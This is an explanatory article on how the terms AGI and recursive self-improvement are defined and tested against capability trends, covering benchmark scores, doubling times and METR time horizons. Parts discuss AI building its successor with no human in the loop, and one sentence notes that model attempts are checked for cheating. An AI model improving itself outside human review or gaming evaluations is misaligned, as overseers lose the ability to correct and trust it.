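# AGI and recursive self-improvement: how the terms relate to measured trends in AI capability

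## What the two terms mean and what a capability trend is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of cognitive tasks. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI improves AI in a loop, so that each improved system is better at making the next improvement. RSI is a way of reaching AGI or of going beyond it. AI companies, researchers and journalists use both terms to describe where the technology is heading. Writers define the terms differently enough that two people can look at the same AI system and test results and disagree about whether either term applies.

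Much of the evidence in these disputes comes from capability trends. A capability trend is a series of measurements of successive AI systems, made on one scale and plotted against time. It might show the share of exam questions that each year's best model answers correctly, or the length of the programming jobs that the model can finish. Connecting a term to a trend requires an operational definition, which specifies what to measure and what result would settle whether the term applies. The early writers on recursive self-improvement had no AI systems worth measuring this way, and they reasoned from first principles.

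### From Good's argument to AI research by AI

The argument behind RSI comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and Good argued that an "intelligence explosion" would then leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) reprints most of the passage that makes this argument. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and thought it more probable than not that someone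 would build the first within the twentieth century.

Most of this argument follows from the definition, because a machine that beats every human at every intellectual activity also beats them at designing machines. But the definition does not determine how much better each generation would be than the last, or how long it would take to build. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, the next improvement is 1%, the one after that 0.1%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but none is more than about 11% better than the first. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a collection of dated quotations from Good onwards, includes the premise that would fill this gap. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers called it the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent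 systems. Hall raised a related doubt in 2007. If humans can build an AI equal to themselves, that AI can build another equal to itself, but it does not follow that either can improve without limit.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, progress will be much faster and will include the creation of still more intelligent entities in still less time. He called this the Singularity and expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030.

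Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, popularized the phrase "recursive self-improvement". His *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) described a "seed AI", a single program built to understand and modify itself, whereas Good had imagined machines designing other machines. The text also distinguishes weak from strong self-improvement. In weak self-improvement, an improver of constant ability works on a growing stock of material. Yudkowsky's example is human culture, in which people with essentially unchanged brains accumulated knowledge at an accelerating pace because knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire. In strong self-improvement, the improvements also make the improver more intelligent. The cultural example matters when reading a trend line because it shows that progress can accelerate without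 the improver becoming more intelligent.

Yudkowsky also divided the development of a seed AI into stages according to who does the improving. At first the program does no more than an optimizing compiler, which speeds up code without changing its design. Later the AI may do a significant portion of the programmers' work, but overall progress still depends almost entirely on their creativity. After that, the AI and the programmers make roughly the same kinds of improvement, but the programmers are better at it. Open-ended self-improvement comes after these stages and continues without any human programmers. Yudkowsky admitted he had no idea at what point it would begin or how fast progress would be afterward.

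*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes this version of RSI as expanding a system's capacity to improve, not merely its performance at tasks. The strictest form is computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, an agent that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has formally proved that the change is beneficial. The Gödel machine is a theoretical standard. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a report by Google DeepMind researchers, that such a machine needs complete knowledge of itself and runs into Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which limit what a formal system can prove.

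Omohundro's 2007 talk, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, uses a less demanding definition, in which a self-improving AI is a system that understands its own behaviour and can change itself in order to improve. The improvements don't have to compound or happen at any particular speed. Omohundro argued that any rational system would want to improve itself whatever its goal, because a more efficient version could do more with the same time, space, matter and energy. The argument applies equally to a chess program and a program built for research.

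By 2026 the usual meaning of recursive self-improvement (RSI) had shifted from a program that edits itself to AI that does AI research. Genewein and colleagues define RSI as AI helping with its own research and development, which produces better AI that can help still more. A footnote adds that "self" means only that the process feeds back on itself. On this definition weak loops already exist, and they cite automated searches for better neural-network designs and AI assistance in designing chips. The term spread widely on social media in June 2026, after Anthropic published a report on how much of its own code its model Claude writes. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI then wrote that it too saw "early signs" of RSI in current systems. Other observers pointed to the gap between agents that carry out engineers' requests and agents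 that manage the whole effort. Three months later Scribner (2026), in *What "RSI" means*, an explainer for the news site Axios, defined RSI as a model's ability to build better versions of itself without human guidance, and reported that it had not arrived. OpenAI and Axios may both be right, since they may have been using different definitions.

### Where definitions of recursive self-improvement conflict

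Cunningham, an economist, quotes 28 publications on recursive self-improvement and related ideas, and finds that most of their terms were never reused after being coined. The quotations conflict on what the "self" is, whether humans must be excluded from the process, and whether acceleration is part of the meaning.

In older texts, the "self" in recursive self-improvement is a single AI. As late as 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote of an early version of an AI designing an improved version of itself. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson wrote of systems that could stand in for any remote research worker at a leading AI company, which makes the self a workforce. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) widens the self to an arrangement of AI agents, humans, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure, and states that recursive improvement does not imply one AI rewriting itself.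 A wider self makes the definition easier to satisfy. A wide enough definition would already include engineers using computers to design faster computers, which they have done for decades.

*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), a survey, defines RSI more narrowly. An AI system must take part in modifying itself, keep the modifications, and use the revised system for further work and improvement. A chatbot that corrects its own draft and then forgets the correction does not meet this definition, though research papers often call this self-improvement. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that label applied to systems that revise their answers, models that train on data they generated, agents that edit their own code, and programs that conduct AI research. They sort the papers by what improves: the system's behaviour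 in use, its trained model, the evaluator that judges its work, or the research process.

Sceptics focus most on the evaluator. An improvement loop needs some signal of what counts as better, and a system that cannot produce a good signal cannot distinguish progress from drift. For this reason, Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is. Salvaggio argues that code and mathematics supply signals that a computer can check automatically, and that gains there do not show that a model can choose research questions or abandon a failing approach. Chen and colleagues' main distinction also depends on the evaluator. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator, while open-ended RSI also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement, with nothing fixed outside the loop to constrain it.

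Writers differ on how much human involvement RSI allows. In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic used the term strictly, for an AI system that could design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Chen and colleagues distinguish loops in which a person reviews each change, loops in which an automatic signal guides the changes while people audit the results, and closed loops with no human review. Nearly all the work they surveyed is of the second kind. If RSI means only closed loops, there is very little of it in the published research, although companies may have gone further than they publish. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses "autonomous" RSI for cases in which AI does much of the work with limited human direction, provided that anyone using the phrase specifies how much human involvement remains and where.

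The last disagreement is over whether recursive self-improvement (RSI) must accelerate. An entry on the AI Alignment Forum, *recursive self improvement*, says it must. It excludes an agent that improves itself in a steady succession of steps, and counts only one that also improves its ability to make improvements, so that each step yields more than the one before. Favaro and Clark's wording doesn't require acceleration, so an AI that built its successor with no human help would qualify even if it took longer than a human team would have. Clark later named both ideas in a newsletter that Cunningham quotes. "Maximalist" RSI is an AI smart enough to design its own successor autonomously, and "prosaic" RSI is "a compounding speedup of the productivity of the AI labs themselves". Either could occur without the other, because the prosaic version requires acceleration but keeps humans in the loop,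 while the maximalist version removes humans but doesn't require acceleration.

### Definitions of AGI

AGI is the younger term. Jasmine Sun's *agi (disambiguation)*, an essay on its history, dates its coining and spread to 2002 and to the researchers Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, who wanted to separate machines of general ability from "narrow" programs that did one thing, such as play backgammon. Definitions have multiplied since, and they differ in kind as well as in difficulty:

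- Economic work is the yardstick in the charter that OpenAI adopted in 2018, where AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".
- Cognitive range is the yardstick for Genewein and colleagues, who mean a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, turn the same kind of idea into a score on tests of human abilities.
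- Ability to learn is what counts for the AI researcher François Chollet, who measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it had.
- Autonomy is prominent in Goertzel's description, which asks for a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control along with the ability to solve problems unknown when the system was built.

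A system could meet some of these definitions and fail others. One that had memorized the solution to every routine office task might do most economically valuable work but still score poorly by Chollet's measure, because it learned nothing new. Another might learn quickly but need a person to set every goal. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats AGI as "a family of related concepts". Its list includes recursive self-improvement itself, in the form of systems that can automate all or nearly all of AI research and development, so for people who use AGI in that sense, the two terms mean the same thing.

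The choice of definition changes forecasts by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work. Those forecasts are old and both dates may be far off, but they are 69 years apart even though the two definitions are similar.

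*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ in ability, education and access to tools, and because there is no agreed list of tasks or way of combining them. Naming the median human, as Genewein and colleagues do, answers part of this objection but leaves the choice of tasks open. They acknowledge that, because current models already exceed humans at many things, a system that reaches the median on most tasks will be far above it on many. The date when AI reaches human level will therefore depend on the tasks at which it is weakest.

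The companies that build AI have no shared definition either. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the definitions used at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as fitted to each company's roadmap, and cites an earlier survey that collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. OpenAI alone has used several definitions of AGI. Its web page *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AI systems "generally smarter than humans" and doesn't mention work or autonomy. Its contract with Microsoft defined AGI as systems able to earn $100 billion in profits, according to press reports that Sun cites. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the company's new statement of principles focuses more on the present than its 2018 charter did. Some researchers have proposed dropping the term AGI.

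### Benchmarks, compute and doubling times

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Because every system is tested on the same tasks, researchers can compare this year's model with last year's. This stops working when the benchmark is saturated, meaning that systems score too close to the maximum for their scores to distinguish them. If one model answers 98% of the questions correctly and a much better one answers 99%, the trend looks flat even though capability has improved considerably. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so measuring long trends requires either a scale with no maximum or a way to combine several tests.

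Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs in training a model, has no ceiling of this kind. Developers can count or estimate it. Genewein and colleagues put the growth of compute in the largest training runs at about fourfold a year over the last decade. The doubling time, the period in which a quantity doubles, is a convenient measure of such growth. A quantity that grows fourfold in a year doubles twice, so its doubling time is six months. For growth by a factor *g* each year, the doubling time in years is log 2 / log *g*, which gives about seven and a half months for threefold growth.

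Graphs of such quantities usually have a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. If compute starts at one unit and quadruples each year, the yearly values are 1, 4, 16 and 64. The increases of 3, 12 and 48 make the curve steepen on an ordinary scale, but on a logarithmic scale the steps are equal and the line is straight. This is exponential growth, which has a constant doubling time. If the line bends upward on the logarithmic scale, the doubling time has shortened and exponential growth has sped up. An upward bend on an ordinary scale doesn't show this, because growth with a constant doubling time also produces one.

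Some accounts of RSI predict hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising with the quantity instead of increasing only once. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the next six, the next three, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into 24 months, which is what "singularity" means mathematically. Genewein and colleagues consider this kind of growth possible in principle for AI that speeds up AI research, but they add that in finite natural systems friction usually slows growth long before that point and produces an S-shaped curve.

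Compute is an input, and its growth does not translate directly into ability. The same report leaves open whether exponential growth in compute, adjusted for better algorithms, brings exponential or linear growth in what AI can do.

### Level, slope and cause

Statements about AGI and RSI can involve three kinds of claims about trends. A level claim is that a trend has reached some value, such as "The largest training run now uses a thousand times the compute of five years ago." A slope claim is that a trend has become steeper, such as "The doubling time of training compute has fallen from six months to four." A cause claim is that a particular thing is driving a trend, such as "The doubling time fell because AI systems are designing better chips." Someone could accept the first two examples and reject the third.

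A level claim needs a scale, a threshold and one sound measurement; the history of the trend is irrelevant. Disputes over level claims therefore tend to be about the threshold or whether the test measures the ability in question. In 2023, a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the argument that followed was mainly about whether the model's results counted as general intelligence, and hardly about the results themselves.

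A claim that progress has sped up or slowed down needs enough measurements before and after the supposed change to distinguish it from ordinary scatter. The measurements must also use the same scale throughout. A new test, a different way of selecting models, or scores nearing a test's maximum can change the trend's slope even if the pace of progress stays the same.

Claims about cause are the hardest to support because nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without the supposed cause. For example, Genewein and colleagues attribute the growth in compute to hardware that delivers about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year and to spending that has grown about 2.5 times a year. Together, these account for nearly all of the fourfold annual rise, so a burst of investment could steepen the trend with no contribution from AI. If discoveries get harder to make as a field matures,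 AI may also do a large and growing share of the research while the trend stays straight, because its help only offsets the rising difficulty. A steeper trend is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the claim that AI is driving progress.

The term AGI usually refers to a level of capability, which a system reaches when it matches human performance on some list of tasks by some standard. One exception is "transformative AI", which Sarma and colleagues include among the definitions in circulation. It often means AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so it describes AI's effect on the economy's growth rate rather than a level of performance.

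RSI is primarily a cause claim, that improvements in AI are producing further improvements in AI, and it often comes with a slope claim. Clark's prosaic version includes both. The maximalist version looks like a level claim because it concerns what one system can do, but people care about that ability because of what it would cause. Figures for the share of code or research that AI performs are also level claims, and they are easy to mistake for evidence of this feedback loop. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that growing AI participation does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process of improvement, and that a better component does not necessarily make the whole system better at research. Yudkowsky's stages had already allowed for an AI that does much of the work while human creativity determines the rate of progress.

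In *built for broad benefit*, OpenAI predicts that within a few years AI doing AI research "will become the determining factor of the pace of progress". Testing that prediction would require a record of the pace of progress and an estimate of what the same researchers would have achieved with the same compute but without AI's help.

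## AGI as a score on tests of human abilities

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a scale for testing whether a system is AGI, with 100% as the pass mark. To qualify, an AI must equal or surpass a well-educated adult in both the breadth of its mental skills ("versatility") and their depth ("proficiency"). They adapt the kinds of tests that psychologists give to people for use on machines, then add up the points.

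Hendrycks and colleagues based their list of abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which shaped almost all the major clinical intelligence tests of recent decades. Psychologists built the theory by giving many people many tests, then using factor analysis to see which scores rose and fell together and infer a smaller number of underlying abilities that would explain the pattern. CHC theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as recalling a list of words, at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues drew ten components from the broad abilities, made each worth 10 points, and tested two OpenAI models.

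| Ability | What the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, essays, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Problems that learned habits can't solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in attention | 2 | 4 |
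| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling fluently without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

### How a system earns points

Most of the points depend on passing a threshold. To earn the two points for common sense, a system must score more than 85% on a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning and more than 80% on one of everyday moral judgement, with no partial credit. It earns both points for science by getting top marks in two science subjects on Advanced Placement exams, which American secondary school pupils take for university credit. For inductive reasoning, the testers use Raven's Progressive Matrices, which are puzzles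 about finding the rule behind a grid of shapes. A system gets no points for scoring below the human median, one point for scoring between the median and the 90th percentile, and two for scoring above that. The system takes the test once with the puzzles described in words and once with pictures.

Unlike ordinary benchmarks, the tests of long-term memory storage span more than one session. The tester gives the system a phone number, a short story or a set of names and faces, then asks about it in a new session after "48 hours' worth of experiences". The new session prevents the system from rereading the earlier conversation.

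Thresholds hide any progress that falls short of them. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that on part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 43.8%, GPT-5 scored 70.8% and people averaged 88.9%. (Adam Khoja is a co-author of the definition.) The two points for visual reasoning require more than 80% on SPACE and on four other tests, so the improvement of 27 percentage points added nothing to the score. A small change can also raise the score sharply. Four points depend on inventing answers to fewer than 5% of the questions in a factual quiz, so a model that went from 6% to 4% would gain all four at once. The score is therefore a poor guide to whether progress is speeding up.

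The standard is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. Full marks on the matrices require a score at the 90th percentile, so nine people in ten would lose points. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100% describes someone highly proficient in every tested area, and that a college degree would not be enough to reach it.

The definition excludes physical skills and economic value by design, and the paper gives separate names to some other kinds of AI that people call AGI. "Replacement AI" does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones. "Recursive AI" carries out all of AI research and development without human input, which is close to the strict sense of RSI. Either might arrive before or after AGI under this definition, so a high score would not be evidence of RSI.

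### The results, and the models since

GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Another version of the paper lists GPT-5's score as 58%, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) uses that figure. Of GPT-5's 30-point gain, 10 points came from images and sound, which GPT-4 as tested could not handle at all, and 13 came from mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning.

Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage. Developers fix a model's internal settings when training ends, and the model begins each session without what it learned in the last one. Users work around this by pasting whole documents or codebases into the conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues call that a "capability contortion", in which a strong ability makes up for a missing one, and argue that it fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

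The project page from Hendrycks and colleagues gives scores for only these two models, and both are now old. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index. According to its page *GPT-5*, the model ranked first of 136 on its release in August 2025 and now ranks 71st of 242. GPT-5 scored 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and the best score is now 96%. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that earlier models scored about 1% on the successor test, ARC-AGI-3, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

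A current model would almost certainly score above 57%, but these results can't be converted into a new total. Hendrycks and colleagues link ARC-AGI-3 to an item on adapting to changed rules, which is worth one point, while long-term memory storage is worth ten. The 57% was measured on one model from 2025, so it isn't an estimate of AI's abilities at the end of 2026.

### Same total, different systems

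With equal weights, a hypothetical system that scores 72% in each of ten abilities has the same total as one that scores 80% in nine and zero in long-term memory storage. The second system would retain nothing new from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues give a more extreme example, a system with a total of 90% and no memory storage, which they describe as having a form of amnesia. They say the total is convenient but could mislead, and recommend publishing all ten scores with it.

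The tie between the two invented systems depends on the weights. If memory storage has weight *w* and the other nine abilities share the rest equally, the even system's total is 72% whatever the value of *w*. The other system's total is 80% × (1 − *w*), which is higher than 72% when *w* is below 10% and lower when *w* is above 10%.

Changing the weights also changes forecasts. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, about 29 months later. With equal weights, the total rose by 30 points in that time. If it kept rising at the same rate, it would gain the remaining 43 points by January 2029. The table repeats the calculation for other weights on memory storage.

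| Weight of memory storage | Even system | System with a zero | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Line reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72% | 80% | 30% | 63% | Spring 2028 |
| 10% | 72% | 72% | 27% | 57% | January 2029 |
| 20% | 72% | 64% | 24% | 51% | January 2030 |
| 30% | 72% | 56% | 21% | 44% | Spring 2031 |

The date changes by three years between the rows, although both models are the same in each. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth but say that other schemes could be reasonable, so no single row is the correct one.

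Extending the straight line to 100% assumes progress in three abilities that did not improve between GPT-4 and GPT-5: memory storage, memory retrieval and speed. This is a worse problem than the line's sensitivity to weights. If those three stayed where they were and the other seven reached full marks, the total would stop at 77%. Khoja and Hiscott use a better method, forecasting each missing ability separately. They judge that ordinary research and engineering will deal with most of them, including vision, sound and invented answers, but that memory storage needs a breakthrough about as large as the one behind the first reasoning models of 2024.

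Fourati objects to the plain average itself, because it lets strength in one ability make up for the absence of another. The alternative is a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*:

M(*p*) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/*p*)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down further, and at *p* = 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together. The even system gets 72% at every value of *p*, while the system with a zero has a geometric mean of zero. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. On that measure GPT-5 falls from 58% to 24%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%.

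The stricter average depends on other choices instead of weights. When *p* is zero or less, a single score of zero would make the whole average zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. The geometric mean of GPT-5's ten scores in the 57% version is then about 15%. If a failed ability counted as 1% instead, it would be about 39%. Fourati also points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were between 10% and 18%. This is weak support for the stricter average, because percentages on different tests aren't on a common scale.

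### Google DeepMind's profiles

In 2023, Google DeepMind set out a scheme for classifying AI systems, called *Levels of AGI*. It rates how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it can do, and its levels run from "emerging" through "competent" and "expert" to "superhuman". As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* recounts, the scheme placed the leading language models of the time at the first level, "Emerging AGI", and no public system at the second. It described what a suite of tests would need to contain but did not supply one.

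Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list ten faculties in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of the basic ones. The researchers leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware and networks, but they recommend measuring it for every task.

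Their protocol has three stages. Evaluators first give the system a broad set of tasks that test particular faculties, keep the questions private so developers cannot train on them, and have an outside party check the results. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, for each faculty, they calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms. The result is a profile of ten percentiles with no overall score. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system with a significant weakness in even one faculty will fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do, and a profile shows where the weakness is.

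The human sample is the main advance on the 2025 score. Burnell and colleagues criticize earlier attempts, including that one, for lacking robust comparisons with people. Unlike "57%", a percentile also gives the share of people tested who did worse.

They describe three patterns of scores but don't call any of them the threshold for AGI. A system may fall below the human median in at least one faculty, exceed the median in all ten, or reach the 99th percentile in all ten. The second pattern is much more demanding than matching an average person. If the ten scores were unrelated, only about one adult in a thousand would beat the median on every one. Human abilities tend to go together, but even if scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, only about one adult in eleven would do so. Most people in the sample would therefore fail this test, and a system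 could fail it too while being able to do most of what most people do.

A profile still requires some choices about weights, because someone has to combine the tasks within each faculty into one score. Burnell and colleagues leave the method open. So far they have published only hypothetical profiles, and they report large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

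The two groups also differ on what to test. Hendrycks and colleagues switch off external tools in the memory tests to find out what the model itself retains. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose the parts and outsiders may be unable to separate them. They admit that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on the software around it, known as a harness. The harness can make a large difference. Forrester reports that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 but 99.9% in OpenAI's own harness, which improved its memory. Whether a 2026 system would still score zero for memory storage may depend on whether the testers count its harness as part of it.

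### Whether the tests measure the same things in machines

Both approaches take their categories from the study of people. A psychologist can infer a lot from a few tests because human abilities are related in known ways. If these abilities are related differently in machines, the same score may support different inferences.

A test has measurement invariance across two populations when its items measure the same thing in both. *Position* (2025), which argues against using human tests on AI, treats this as a condition for any comparison between people and AI models. Researchers can check for it by fitting the same statistical model to both sets of answers and comparing how the items relate to the underlying traits. Without such a check, an AI model's result on a human test can't be treated as a measure of the trait that the test measures in people.

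Raven's matrices show how this goes wrong. They measure reasoning in people with normal sight, who see the shapes without effort. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models score 15 to 40 points higher when they receive the puzzles as text rather than images, and beat most people on the text version. They suspect that the models' remaining weakness is in perception. If so, the image version partly tests a machine's vision, and the ten abilities overlap. Visual items account for all ten points for visual processing, four of the points for working memory and two of the points for reasoning, so a system with poor vision can lose 16 points even though the scheme nominally gives vision ten.

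In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test, giving text versions of 13 classic psychology tasks to 54 downloadable models and comparing the answers with published human data. The models correctly repeated nine digits in order 75% of the time, compared with 33% for people. They correctly repeated three digits backwards 61% of the time, compared with 96% for people. In people, success at repeating nine digits would predict success at reversing three, but it did not for the models. The digits stayed visible to the models throughout, so repeating them in order was closer to copying than to remembering.

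In the same study, Hou and colleagues tested whether human categories help predict how models will do. They sorted the tasks into five groups, such as working memory and social reasoning, and checked whether a model's scores on all but one task in a group improved the prediction of its score on the remaining task. The groups did not reliably predict scores better than random groups of the same size. This counts against applying the structure of human tests to machines, though the five groups were not the ten CHC abilities. The largest model also had 141 billion parameters, and 51 of the 54 models answered without working through the problem first, so stronger reasoning models might behave differently.

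There is better evidence that a total score is meaningful. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so an average ranks them sensibly. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis to the scores of 156 language models on ten common benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), assigned benchmarks to CHC abilities and found a general factor that accounted for 65.6%.

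However, ranking models does not measure how general they are. The common factor may largely reflect model size, since Hendrycks and colleagues cite work showing that models' abilities correlate highly with the compute used to train them. Factor analysis also uses only differences between models, so if every model scores zero for memory storage, the analysis can't detect that this ability is missing. Models can therefore show a strong general factor even if they all lack an ability that every healthy adult has.

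Hendrycks and colleagues rely less on the structure of human abilities than their use of CHC theory might suggest. They give on-the-spot reasoning the same weight as every other ability because, although it predicts people's results on other tests, it may not do so for AI. On this reading, CHC theory supplies a checklist of things people can do. The findings about structure don't invalidate the checklist, because a system that can't remember yesterday's conversation lacks an ability regardless of how test results correlate. However, the findings do undermine the inference that a system has a whole ability because it passes a few sample items.

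### Which definitions would certify AGI

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, published in June 2026 by J. E. Aguilera Briones, compares this kind of definition with its rivals. Its framework, DAF-AGI, sorts definitions into five families by what they count: performance on tasks, replacement of human workers, position on a ladder of levels, a full profile of human abilities, and efficiency in learning new skills. A typical claim is that AGI has arrived because current systems outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones asks which family of definitions would make that claim true.

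Only the performance-based definitions would count the systems as AGI, and only for someone who accepts the chosen tasks as broad enough. The systems ranked as "emerging" on DeepMind's levels, failed the full-profile definition because of gaps such as memory, and failed the learning-efficiency definition because of their results on ARC-AGI-2. The economic definition couldn't be applied without evidence about jobs. The claim's standard, the well-educated adult, comes from a definition that requires the whole profile of abilities, but the evidence for the claim covers only selected tasks.

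The result partly follows from the method, since Aguilera Briones wrote the claim in the performance family's terms and did all the scoring alone. It also depends on evidence from 2024 and 2025. The best competition entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24% then, and Epoch AI now lists a best score of 96%, so the learning-efficiency verdict might be different today. The full-profile verdict is less likely to change as long as the memory storage score remains zero. Aguilera Briones rated the full-profile family high for having a usable test, fixing its breadth in advance and specifying whom it compares machines with, but only partial for stability, because testers can still choose the weights and how to adapt the tests.

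Khoja and Hiscott make the best case for a score despite these problems. In the autumn of 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy put AGI about a decade away, while Jack Clark of Anthropic expected AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in many fields by the end of 2026 or 2027. Without a shared test, nobody can tell how much of their disagreement is about the future and how much is about what AGI means. The score provides a test that a system can fail, and it identifies which abilities are missing. Hendrycks and colleagues add that they specify tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so evaluators can replace questions that developers have trained on. Anyone can grade a system by hand, and a critic who disputes the total can point to the item they disagree with.

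Such a definition also makes forecasts testable. Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on the essay with Hiscott, Khoja wrote that the newest models had increased confidence in those figures. A system with no long-term memory storage could not reach 95%, so the forecast is also a prediction that someone will solve that problem.

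## Time horizons: how long a task AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI systems, rates them by the length of the tasks they can complete. A task's length is the time a skilled person takes to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, usually 50%, so a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The calculation doesn't include the model's own working time, which is usually several times shorter.

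METR's chart of time horizons against model release dates shows what is probably the best-known trend in AI capability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, say it helped prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. They also point out that a horizon is a statistical estimate, unlike a physical measurement such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air.

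### How METR calculates a horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure, which begins with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained and has a clear goal that a program can check. METR hires contractors with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can.

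The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully. If one contractor needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. METR typically collects about four attempts per task. According to Nguyen and Fithian, it had no usable times for 29% of tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

The AI model then makes six separate attempts at each task, generally with the same instructions and tools as the contractors. Programs and human reviewers check the attempts for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task:

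ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the probability that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person *t* minutes. A higher α means a more capable model. β determines how quickly success falls off, because each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by e^(−β). Solving for the length at which the probability equals *q* gives the horizon:

*t*(*q*) = 2^((α − ln(*q* / (1 − *q*))) / β)

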